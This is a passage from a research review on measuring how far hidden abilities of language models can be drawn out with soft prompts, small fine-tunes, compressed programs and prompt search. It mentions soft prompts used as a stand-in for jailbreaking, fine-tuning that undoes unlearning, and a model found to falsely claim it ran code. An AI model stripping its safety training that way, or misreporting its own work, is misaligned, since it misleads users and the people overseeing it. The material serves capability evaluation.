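Nordby uses the chat-tuning experiment as a stand-in for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to drop behaviour its developers trained into it. The chat version of TinyLlama predicts web text slightly worse than the version it came from, with a loss of 2.3342 against 2.3097. With 64 soft tokens its loss falls to 2.2935, which is better than the original's. But a prompt of the same length also improves the original, to 2.2848, so the chat model's result doesn't show that the prompt completely removed the chat tuning. The original's gain is about 60% as large as the chat model's, and that share of the chat model's gain probably comes from adapting to RedPajama. When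 both models are prompted, the gap between them shrinks by about 64%, from 0.0245 to 0.0087. The prompted chat model's samples still tended to drift into dialogue, though Nordby found the model much more willing to engage in questionable behaviour.

In the pathfinding task, the model sees a small grid with obstacles and has to output a route. The prompt specifies how many wasted and illegal moves the route should contain. In one sample, the largest model met these conditions perfectly, with two wasted and two illegal moves. In another, it declared a grid unsolvable when a route existed. The loss was worse with a 64-token soft prompt than with a 16-token one, but most of the larger models' training losses were still falling when Nordby stopped the runs. The longer prompt might have overtaken the shorter one with more training, so these results don't show the prompt length at which the loss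 stops improving.

### Why a falling loss need not mean a latent skill

For chess, Nordby tested up to 1,024 soft tokens. The 70-million-parameter model levelled off at about 512, with a loss of 0.994, while the 160-million-parameter model improved slightly, from 0.92 at 512 to 0.91 at 1,024. This is the greatest distance in the study, but it is weak evidence of a deeply buried ability that a long prompt can reach, because even the best model rarely produced valid moves. One sample had illegal moves in a nearly correct format, and many others turned into text that was not chess notation.

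The loss can fall this far with very little chess knowledge because it averages over every token. The games are written as moves such as "e2e4", which gives a piece's starting square and then its destination. If each character were one token, a model that knew only the format (a letter from a to h, a digit from 1 to 8, the same again, then a space) would have a loss of ln 8, or 2.08, on each of the first four characters and zero on the space, for an average of 1.66. Learning which squares are popular would reduce the loss further without requiring the model to know where any piece stands. Nordby similarly suspects that the prompts activated many small mechanisms that improve surface features, and that the models have no significant latent ability to play. The models might also know chess in another notation but be unable to show it because no soft prompt can both translate the moves and bring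 out the knowledge. The share of legal moves would have been a better target than the loss.

Soft prompts can even get good predictions from an untrained network. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained six soft tokens to make a one-layer transformer with random weights predict coin flips, inferring the coin's bias from earlier flips. The prompted network came close to the best possible predictor for 50 flips, the length of the training sequences, and then rapidly got worse. Genewein and colleagues take this to mean that fairly complex algorithms are easily available in the untrained network. If this counts as a latent capability, then even networks with random weights have latent capabilities, and the term is not much use to an evaluator. A sensible check would be to train the same kind of prompt on a randomly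 initialised copy of the model and credit the real model only with what it does better.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a more general result about a network with one attention layer, random weights and a single query x as its input. For almost every draw of the weights, they can construct a soft prompt that makes the output approximate any function f from a broad class of continuous functions. Each soft token i encodes a point x_i and the value y_i of the function there. Attention then averages the stored values, giving the most weight to the points nearest the query:

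output(x) ≈ Σ_i y_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²) / Σ_i exp(−‖x − x_i‖² / 2h²)

The number h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Everything specific to f is in the prompt, and the network only looks it up, which takes many tokens. If f changes at most in proportion to distance and its inputs vary in d dimensions, the bound on the squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving the bound takes about 4 times as many tokens in two dimensions and 64 times as many in ten. A long soft prompt is therefore a reason to suspect that the ability is in the prompt rather than the model.

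### How much one soft token holds

Even a soft prompt of one vector can encode a long passage of text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate vector for each passage so that a frozen model would reproduce the passage from that vector alone. With over 99% of tokens predicted correctly, Pythia-410M could reproduce up to 96 tokens of book text and Llama-3.1-8B up to 1,568. Since a model can guess some of the text without the vector, they also measured how many bits the vector removed from the loss, which was about 431 for Pythia-410M and 4,866 for Llama-3.1-8B. A token from Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 can carry at most 17 bits, so by this measure one soft token for Llama carries as much information as nearly 290 freely chosen text tokens.

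A conditional distance of one therefore does not mean that one well-chosen word would be enough. The amount of information a soft token can hold also varies between models. Kuratov and colleagues measured about 2,120 bits per vector in the one-billion-parameter Llama and more than twice that in the eight-billion version, so a larger model may need fewer soft tokens partly because each one holds more. Size is not the only factor, since the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model could reproduce less text from a vector than the 1.4-billion version.

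These capacities also cast doubt on Nordby's longer distances. Pythia-410M can reproduce 96 tokens of a book from one vector, but when Nordby trained one vector to make the same model repeat nine tokens, the loss was still 2.82, and a sample shows the right fragments in the wrong order. Nordby's task was different, because the prompt had to work after many different web pages and keep the repetition going. Still, the vector could clearly hold nine tokens, so some of the measured distance probably reflects how hard it was to train the prompt in only 512 steps.

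Converting the number of prompt vectors to bits would make it easier to compare with task complexity, but the conversion is imprecise. Pythia-410M has embeddings of 1,024 numbers, so a prompt of 64 vectors stored at 16 bits per number takes up about a million bits. If each vector holds about 431 usable bits, the same prompt holds fewer than 28,000 usable bits.

### What input tuning cannot change

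*Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature* (Bailey et al., 2023) reports that soft prompts lie in regions of the embedding space away from those that contain natural language, and warns that they are uninterpretable and could be used to manipulate models. Evaluators might object that a soft prompt exploits the model instead of instructing it, so it may reveal little about how the model responds to text. Nordby agrees that soft prompts exploit the model but replies that this is the goal, since the test is meant to use every means of control that the input offers. This is a good answer if the question is whether any input can produce a behaviour, but a poor one if the question is whether somebody typing into a chat window could produce it.

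There are limits to this kind of exploitation. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove one for attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Position i takes a weighted average of information from the positions j, with weights

A_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ_r exp(a_ir)

where the score a_ij depends only on the vectors at i and j. A soft token s at the front, in position 0, adds a term to the sum in the denominator but leaves the scores between content positions as they were. The new weights are therefore

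A′_ij = A_ij (1 − A′_i0)

If a word gave weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three other words, and the soft token takes half of its attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. They are still in the ratio 6:3:1. The layer's output becomes a mixture of its old output t_i and a fixed vector:

t′_i = A′_i0 W_V s + (1 − A′_i0) t_i

W_V is one of the model's weight matrices. The soft token can shift the output in a direction that does not depend on the content, and the content affects only the size of the shift. Fine-tuning can change the scores themselves.

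The proof compares attention within one layer for the same content vectors, so it applies directly only to the first layer. In later layers the vectors have already shifted, so relative attention can change too, though Petrov and colleagues show that it changes in a more restricted way than under fine-tuning. They tested this with prefix-tuning, a stronger variant of soft prompting that supplies trained vectors at every layer. A one-layer transformer trained to sort digits in ascending order got 91% of sequences right. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix got 0%, because the model still attended to the smallest digits first. But when the model had been trained on a random mix of four tasks (ascending, descending, add one, add two), a prefix could make it perform any of them with at least 90% accuracy.

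With a trained prefix, a deeper model trained on the same four tasks could also sort in ascending order and then add one, a combination absent from its training data, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs, which needs a different pattern of attention. In a smaller model, a prefix got 0% on the counting task while a low-rank adapter with the same number of trainable values reached 92%, so this kind of failure was not due to a lack of trainable values.

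Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. This inference works in their toy models, where the attention patterns reveal the cause of the failure. In larger models, an unfinished training run can look the same as a missing skill. They also leave open how far the limits apply to large pretrained models, and whether they apply to soft prompts placed after the content.

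The theorem does not conflict with Hsu and Lai's result, because their network receives only one content vector and so has no relative attention over content to change. Other universality proofs use weights chosen to make the proof work. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that prompts can steer towards any function in a large class, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that such constructions do not capture how pretrained models behave. In a construction by Petrov and colleagues, one soft token can select any mapping from a single input token to a single output token. With a vocabulary of ten tokens there are 10^10 such mappings, while one ordinary prompt token could select at most ten. The soft token works as a lookup table, and real models do not normally learn to read their inputs that way.

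The coin experiments show another limit. Genewein and colleagues first trained a transformer on coins of every possible bias, so that it learned to estimate the bias from the flips it had seen. They then tried to make it predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six ordinary tokens, each a made-up flip, are not enough. After one head and five tails, the ideal estimate is (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%, and no other six flips come closer. Six soft tokens made the model's predictions optimal. But when the coin was equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 80% of the time, no soft prompt reached the optimum, even with 25 tokens, whereas tuning the weights did. In the theory, a prompt acts as evidence about which coin is in use. More evidence narrows the estimate towards one value, but here the model needed to treat both 20% and 80% as possible. Soft tokens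 failed here even though the theory strictly covers only ordinary ones.

Some outputs are hard to elicit for reasons that have little to do with what a model knows. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) trained prompts to make four pretrained models match chosen probabilities for the next token. Targets that put nearly all the probability on a few tokens, or spread it almost evenly, were easier to match than those in between. Soft prompts generally got closer than prompts made of ordinary tokens, but had trouble with the same targets. Randomly initialised models showed the same pattern, so pretraining is not the cause. One known constraint is that a model computes its scores for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter vector. The one-billion-parameter Llama computes 128,256 scores from only 2,048 numbers. These limits may not matter much for capability testing, because distributions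 produced by language models, including models other than the one being prompted, were easier to match than random ones.

### Soft prompts and written instructions

If soft prompts could be translated into words, an evaluator could find one by gradient descent and then check whether the text version works. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the obvious translation, replacing each vector with the nearest word in the embedding table, is unreliable. The researchers trained soft prompts for GPT-2 on five classification tasks while pulling the vectors towards an unrelated text, such as the instructions for a different task. The nearest words matched that text almost perfectly on most of the tasks, and accuracy typically fell by only about 2%.

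*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) directly compared a soft prompt with written instructions. The researchers took pairs of models, a "student" and a "teacher" that developers had made from it by reinforcement learning. They collected the teacher's correct answers and trained a soft prompt, usually of 256 vectors, to make the unchanged student more likely to produce them. In 22 of 23 settings across mathematics, programming and agent tasks, with models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the teacher's gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it raised one student's score from 24.9% to 45.65%, slightly above its teacher's 44.05%. Some of the recoveries overstate the method's success. The highest, 200%, comes from a teacher that scored only 2.62 points above its student, and the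 researchers picked the best checkpoint using the test questions.

For one mathematics prompt, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the student's next-token probabilities were from the teacher's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The soft prompt lowered the average divergence on the teacher's answers from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. It mainly made the student question and check intermediate results, with words like "But" and "Check" becoming more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the soft prompt with written instructions. Telling the model to question and check each intermediate result closed 2.1% of the gap, a longer version closed 1.6%, and a neutral instruction to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%. Raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to high closed none of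 it. Before training, the soft prompt's random starting vectors closed about 2%.

The comparison isn't fair to the written instructions, because gradient descent fitted the soft prompt to thousands of the teacher's answers, while the researchers wrote three instructions by hand and did not search for better ones. They also report no test scores for the instructions, so the instructions might have improved accuracy without making the student's wording resemble the teacher's. The comparison also covers only one prompt for one model. Still, it suggests that trying a few sensible instructions can miss nearly all of a change that the input can produce.

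Zhang and colleagues also varied the prompt's length, which gives something close to a conditional-distance curve for a much larger model than Nordby's. The student scored 76.7% on mathematics and the teacher 90.5%. Two vectors recovered 51% of the difference, 8 recovered 74%, 32 recovered 90%, and 256 recovered 93%, but 512 recovered only 88%. The distance to half of the gain is therefore at most two soft tokens. They caution that length does not measure information, since each vector contains many continuous values (2,880 in this model). Still, two vectors are a very small addition to a 20-billion-parameter model, so the student could probably already do most of what they brought out. Finding the vectors required a large set of worked answers from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, which the token count does not reflect.

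## Experiments that change the weights: parameters, examples and bytes

Fine-tuning can produce behaviour that no prompt would, but it can also give a model abilities it never had, so a higher score after training may reflect either an existing ability or a new one. Several groups have tried to distinguish the two by limiting how much training can add, or by measuring how much it added, in ordinary models where nobody has deliberately hidden an ability.

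### Training a few parameters chosen at random

Each step of full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. A researcher can instead pick a small number k of parameters at random, compute the gradient as usual, and update only those k. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (Donoway, Joren et al., NeurIPS 2025) used this method to measure how much of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one could be recovered with different numbers of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For comparison, a rank-8 adapter can have 65,536 trainable values for a single weight matrix.

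A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of parameters and the share recovered. Suppose the curve is logistic in the logarithm of k, with 50% recovery at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000. Then

recovery(k) ≈ 1 / (1 + (100/k)^0.64)

This gives 19% at 10 parameters, 81% at 1,000 and 99% at 100,000. Closing the first half of the gap takes 100 parameters, while going from 81% to 95% takes another 9,000. A statement that an ability is "100 parameters away" therefore needs to include a target score.

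Choosing the parameters at random makes the result more informative, because a choice based on a search for the best ones would itself have carried information about the task. Anyone who knows the random seed can work out which parameters to change, so only their new values have to be supplied. At 16 bits each, 10 values come to 160 bits and 100 values to 1,600 bits. This is the most information the model can take from the training set, however large the set is. By contrast, a soft prompt of a single vector can carry thousands of bits.

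According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, the pattern holds across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes. It also holds for reasoning models and when models spend more computation on their answers. The parameter counts are upper bounds on the number needed.

It is less clear what the first half of the gap consists of. A pretrained model can lose many marks by not answering in the expected form, as text-davinci-002 did on StrategyQA, and a few hundred bits could easily fix that. To find out whether those bits also bring out the skill itself, an evaluator would have to teach the model the format first and then measure the gap that remains.

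### Thirteen parameters and a reward

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used a different way of restricting the training, which they call TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix W, they compute a singular value decomposition, which breaks the matrix into directions ranked by strength, and keep the top two. The correction then has the form

W′ = W + UΣ (Σ_i v_i P_i) Vᵀ

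The matrices U, Σ and V come from W, and each P_i is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v_i, and several weight matrices can share them. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven such matrices in each, so 196 trained parameters is one per matrix. With 13 parameters, about 15 matrices share each one.

The researchers trained these parameters by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rewarding the model when its final answer was correct. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, and the share of the gap to full fine-tuning that each adapter closed.

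| Trained parameters (7B / 3B model) | 7B: average score | 7B: gap recovery | 3B: average score | 3B: gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 0% | 32.7 | 0% |
| 13 / 16 | 50.1 | 66% | 37.1 | 29% |
| 49 / 63 | 49.6 | 62% | 39.9 | 47% |
| 196 / 252 | 53.2 | 87% | 45.0 | 80% |
| 392 / 504 | 54.4 | 95% | 46.1 | 88% |
| All | 55.2 | 100% | 48.0 | 100% |

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes, which is about the size of a short phrase of plain text and too little to hold a course in mathematics. The larger model also gets further with fewer trained parameters, and Morris and colleagues find the same trend across the Qwen2.5 family. They suggest that trillion-parameter models may need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks.

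The best-known result is less certain than the averages. Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised the 7B model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. But elsewhere they list the untrained model's score as 88.2%, a figure from another group's work, which would make the gain about 3 points. They do not explain why the two untrained scores differ, though the cause could be the prompt or how the software reads answers. The gains are clearer on harder tests. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, training 13 parameters raised the score from 30.0% to 54.5%.

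Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with the same number of parameters. On GSM8K, it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues explain this by the kind of information each method supplies. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, but that bit is about correctness. A written solution contains far more information, most of it about wording, and the training loss does not separate the parts that matter from the rest. A tiny adapter may therefore use up its capacity imitating the writer's style. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and they note that the comparison might change if the demonstrations were the model's own outputs, whose style it would not have to learn. An evaluator who fine-tunes a small adapter on human solutions and sees little improvement should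 at least consider this explanation before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

These results provide little evidence about tasks on which a model almost never succeeds, because reinforcement learning needs successes to reward, and this model already solved at least three-quarters of the GSM8K problems.

Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. If so, the 13 parameters may partly bring out familiarity with this kind of question, though that familiarity was already in the weights. Their tentative explanation for the whole effect is that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, mainly by writing longer solutions. This is consistent with the effect of Zhang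 and colleagues' soft prompt, which made a model question and check its work more often.

The parameter counts in the two studies are not directly comparable. Changing one TinyLoRA number shifts many weights at once, along directions the model already uses strongly, while changing a single parameter chosen at random may have almost no effect. Bits are a fairer unit, but like parameter counts, they don't include the thousands of problems used to find the right values.

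### Using the limit as a test

A limit on trainable parameters can also help distinguish behaviours a model already tends towards from behaviours it would have to learn. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests this on tendencies, meaning things a model can do but rarely does. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models tested, a large automated search had already found prompts that make it falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

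Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of each behaviour, updating only a random fraction of the values in a LoRA adapter. They divided the resulting score for the behaviour by the score after training the whole adapter. With 5% of the values, this ratio was 0.64 for fabricated code execution and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Only an intermediate limit separated the behaviours, because the model learned none of them when too few values were trained and all of them when the whole adapter was.

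The control behaviours may be harder to learn. For example, recommending hard drugs goes against the model's safety training, which could slow learning whether or not the model has a hidden tendency. Comparing models avoids some of this problem. Google's Gemma 3 27B, which is known to express apparent distress in long conversations, recovered that behaviour with 15–25% of an adapter, while a Qwen and an OLMo model of similar size did not. But in a comparison of behaviours within Gemma, 5% was enough. The threshold evidently depends on the experiment, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour.

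### How many bits the models absorbed

Restricting the trainable parameters limits how much information training can add, whereas excess description length (EDL) estimates how much the model absorbed from its labels. *Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, reports EDL for fine-tuning on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When the model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were in many cases enough to unlock much of its best performance. Teaching a model an ability it lacked, to a comparable level, took orders of magnitude more information.

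Donoway and colleagues summarise what appear to be the same experiments in their paper on the theory of EDL. The models included Llama 3 at 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B, which was presumably trained on a collection of simple synthetic children's stories and so had little chance to pick up other skills. With more training examples, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as the theory predicts.

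These patterns don't establish that prior knowledge causes the difference, because the tasks classed as elicitation may just have been easier. To test this, the researchers chose a task that a model had to be taught. They first taught the model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with operators, and then fine-tuned it on the original task. The information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and EDL per token no longer rose early on but fell steadily, as is typical of elicitation. The task was the same in both cases, so its difficulty cannot explain the change.

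This is the strongest evidence so far that EDL depends on a model's prior knowledge. The experiment shows that prior knowledge lowers EDL, but an evaluator wants to infer prior knowledge from a low EDL. That inference is riskier, because a model can also learn a trivial rule from a few bits. The experiment also doesn't show that teaching in two stages takes fewer resources overall, since the preliminary lesson requires some too.

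The experiments also showed that an adapter is too small to match full fine-tuning once EDL per trainable parameter passes a threshold. Donoway and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. An adapter with 10,000 parameters would start to fall behind at 100 to 1,000 bits in elicitation, and only above 10,000 bits in teaching. Oddly, the same adapter holds less in elicitation than in teaching. Donoway and colleagues relate this to how little new structure there is to encode in an elicited task, but they regard the theoretical basis as an open question. Anyone using the threshold to choose an adapter has to know beforehand whether the task calls for elicitation or teaching.

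### Prompts, datasets and adapters as programs

Neither parameter counts nor EDL cover prompting, but task complexity does. To find upper bounds on it, Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in three ways:

1. **A compressed prompt.** The prompt contains a few worked examples and, in one version, an explanation of the task. The model itself compresses the text, so tokens that it expects take few bits. The program unpacks the prompt and puts it in front of each test question.
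2. **A compressed training set.** The model compresses a batch of examples, trains on it, and then compresses the next batch. The program reverses this, unpacking each batch and training on it in turn. This resembles Alice's message to Bob in the definition of EDL, except that Bob already had the questions, while the program must contain them along with the answers.
3. **An adapter.** The researchers train a low-rank adapter on the full dataset and store its values at 16 bits each. Even a rank-1 adapter for one matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 8,192 values, or 131,072 bits. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA shortens the program by learning how many values to keep and how precisely to store them.

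The length of the Python script counts too. The researchers varied the number of examples, the learning rate and the type of adapter, and kept the programs that no other program beat on both length and score. They used three openly released models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, each taken after the first stage of pretraining.

Without help, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.63 to 34.43. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation, on a 100-point scale. For instruction following, the models needed programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on IFEval, a test with rules such as "use only lowercase".

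Most of the bits in the shortest programs probably encode Python code. The script for prompting takes 3,704 bits, so if the 4,358-bit program contains a prompt, the compressed prompt takes only about 650 bits. The translation prompt would likewise take fewer than 300 bits. Prompts that short could hardly teach a model arithmetic or French. It seems more likely that the pretrained models failed to infer the task from a bare question, and that the default scores mostly measured this failure.

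Prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, compressed training sets among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest. This order partly follows from how the methods work. A prompt can be very short, but the model's memory limits how many examples a prompt can hold. An adapter has a large minimum size, whatever the task. An evaluator who tried only adapters would overestimate the program length needed for a modest score, while one who tried only prompts might never reach a high score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried combining a small training set with a few trained parameters, but found no shorter programs. They say this could mean that their curves are already close to the limit, or just that this combination does not work.

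### What post-training changes

Companies follow pretraining with post-training, which uses example conversations and reinforcement learning to turn a model that continues text into an assistant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B before and after post-training, and on untrained, randomly initialised copies.

No program tested got a control copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. Even full fine-tuning on 395,000 mathematics examples could not make up for the missing pretraining, so the pretrained model must have contributed most of what was needed for the higher score.

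Post-training greatly shortened the programs. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and one of 25 million bits to reach its best score on instruction following. The post-trained version improved little with programs longer than about 10,000 bits. The Qwen models in the table above had also been post-trained, which may help explain why Morris and colleagues needed so few parameters.

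It is unclear how much of this shortening comes from surfacing what pretraining had already taught, for two reasons. First, Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data for both models included the training material for GSM8K and IFEval. The models may have learned these tasks during post-training, which would leave little for a later program to supply. To separate the two effects, the researchers also measured translation and a test of logical inference between sentences. Second, the best scores also rose after post-training. SmolLM3 reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K before post-training and 82.8% after it. They found no program that brought the earlier version to the higher score, so program lengths before and after post-training can't be compared at that score.

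Post-training also supplies a great deal of information. The count excludes this information once it is part of the weights, which is partly why the later program is short. SmolLM3's developers, for example, used 37.5 billion distinct tokens, or about 150 gigabytes.

One of the program lengths measured for pretrained models is almost certainly far too high. SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of 50 billion bits (about 6.2 gigabytes), roughly enough to store all three billion weights. But those fine-tuned weights came from training on a dataset that Vergara-Browne and colleagues elsewhere put at about 30 million bits. A program containing the dataset and the same training code should recreate them in less than a thousandth of the length, if training runs exactly the same way each time. The claim that pretrained models can need gigabytes of adaptation rests on this kind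 of figure, so it probably reflects an inefficient way of storing the fine-tuned weights.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Researchers have argued about what post-training does since 2023, when *LIMA* (Zhou et al.) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. ("Alignment" here means adapting a model to a task, not making it safe.) Zhou and colleagues supported the hypothesis by turning a pretrained model into a strong assistant with only 1,000 training examples. Others supported it by training very few parameters, or by writing a prompt that made a pretrained model follow instructions without further training.

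Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all of these as ways of finding a short program. Their version of the hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex on their own can be done by a short program with access to a pretrained model. They use this version to answer two criticisms.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra et al., 2024) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) argue that the hypothesis is incomplete. If a model already has the knowledge, a few examples should bring it close to its best performance, but in many tasks scores keep rising with much more training. The reply is that the distance, measured here in program length, depends on the target score. For Olmo3-32B, a 4,358-bit program was enough to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. A program of about 1.2 million bits reached 78.4%, so the last 6 points took around 275 times the length. Much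 longer programs hardly improved on that. Supporters and critics of the hypothesis can therefore both describe this curve correctly while citing different points on it.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, raise a different objection. They call knowledge superficial if adjusting only the model's final layer, which turns its internal state into scores for the next token, can bring it out. Adjusting that layer is not enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so they conclude that fine-tuning on these tasks does something deeper. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the method on Olmo3-7B and found that it gave long programs with poor scores. They see no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a change in the final layer can reach. The 13-parameter experiments support them, because very small changes spread through the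 layers can have large effects on mathematical performance. Still, Chen and colleagues have a fair argument against the view that post-training only changes a model's choice of words, because if it did, adjusting the final layer should have worked better.

The reply based on scores makes the hypothesis hard to test, because without a fixed threshold for length or score, almost any result is compatible with this version of it. The curve is more informative than the label. It shows that anyone with the model and half a kilobyte of the right material could reach a school-mathematics score of 72%, and that a few more points were much harder to get. But GSM8K is a familiar kind of test, and the curve for a dangerous or unusual task may not have the same shape.

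### Abilities that a model never learned

The randomly initialised copies show that short programs cannot bring out every ability in every model. If they could, the results above would mean little. But the copies lack language as well as mathematics, so a better comparison would be a model that is generally competent but has never encountered one particular subject.

Developers can produce something close to this by filtering the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed documents about hazardous biology before training and left the rest largely intact. The resulting models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted for much longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model have a poorer record. Kane and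 colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that a few steps of fine-tuning recovered behaviour that such "unlearning" methods were supposed to have removed.

Before fine-tuning, a filtered model and an unlearned one may get the same low score on a test of the subject. They differ in how much training it takes to raise the score, which is what a distance is meant to capture. The distance is finite even for a filtered model, since enough data will eventually teach the subject. A prompt can also supply the missing material, like the French–English dictionary, and the filtered models could still use information provided this way.

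## Experiments that search over text prompts and samples

Rewording a request, or sending the same request many times, can reveal abilities that a single ordinary prompt misses.

### Proposing, scoring and revising prompts

A prompt search starts with a proposed prompt, scores it on questions with known answers, then repeatedly revises and rescores it. Kojima and colleagues did one round of this by hand when they compared nine phrasings of "Let's think step by step". The same process can be used to choose which worked examples to show.

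Anyone with the model's weights can use gradients to choose revisions to a prompt. Wang and colleagues did this to search for text prompts that would produce chosen next-token probabilities. They went through a five-token prompt from left to right, using the gradient at each position to estimate which token in the vocabulary would lower the loss most. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between one token's vector and another's, even though the two vectors may be far apart.

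A language model can also do the revising, which requires no access to weights. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) start with a simple prompt and repeat these steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the pool of candidates and run it on a few training questions.
2. Collect the model's reasoning, its scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
3. Show all of this to a language model, which diagnoses the mistakes and rewrites the prompt.
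4. Test the new prompt on the same questions. If it does better, add it to the pool and score it on a separate validation set.

When choosing which prompt to revise in step 1, GEPA favours those that score best on at least one validation question, even if their average is mediocre. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points from always revising the prompt with the best average.

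The table compares GEPA on Qwen3 8B with MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and worked examples together, and with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | Default | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
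| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

GEPA beat reinforcement learning with GRPO on five of the six tasks, using between 1,839 and 7,051 attempts per task against GRPO's 24,000. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. A longer run might have changed the ranking, so this result doesn't show that prompts can generally get more out of a model than training can. But an evaluator could clearly improve a model's performance substantially with relatively few attempts and no access to the weights.

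The biggest gains probably come from replacing starting prompts that explained little. One starting prompt for HotpotQA asked for a search query given a question and a summary, without mentioning that a first search had already taken place. The optimised prompt explains that the query should find documents the first search missed. This looks more like a proper description of the task than a trick that works on one model. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0, about 74% of the gain from prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

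A search can also put knowledge into the prompt. When Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write code for an unfamiliar AMD processor, the feedback included relevant passages from technical manuals. A single optimised prompt raised the code's average use of the processor's vector hardware from 4.25% to 26.85%. If that prompt passes on what the manuals say, it supplies knowledge, much as the French–English dictionary does, and the gain is not purely elicitation.

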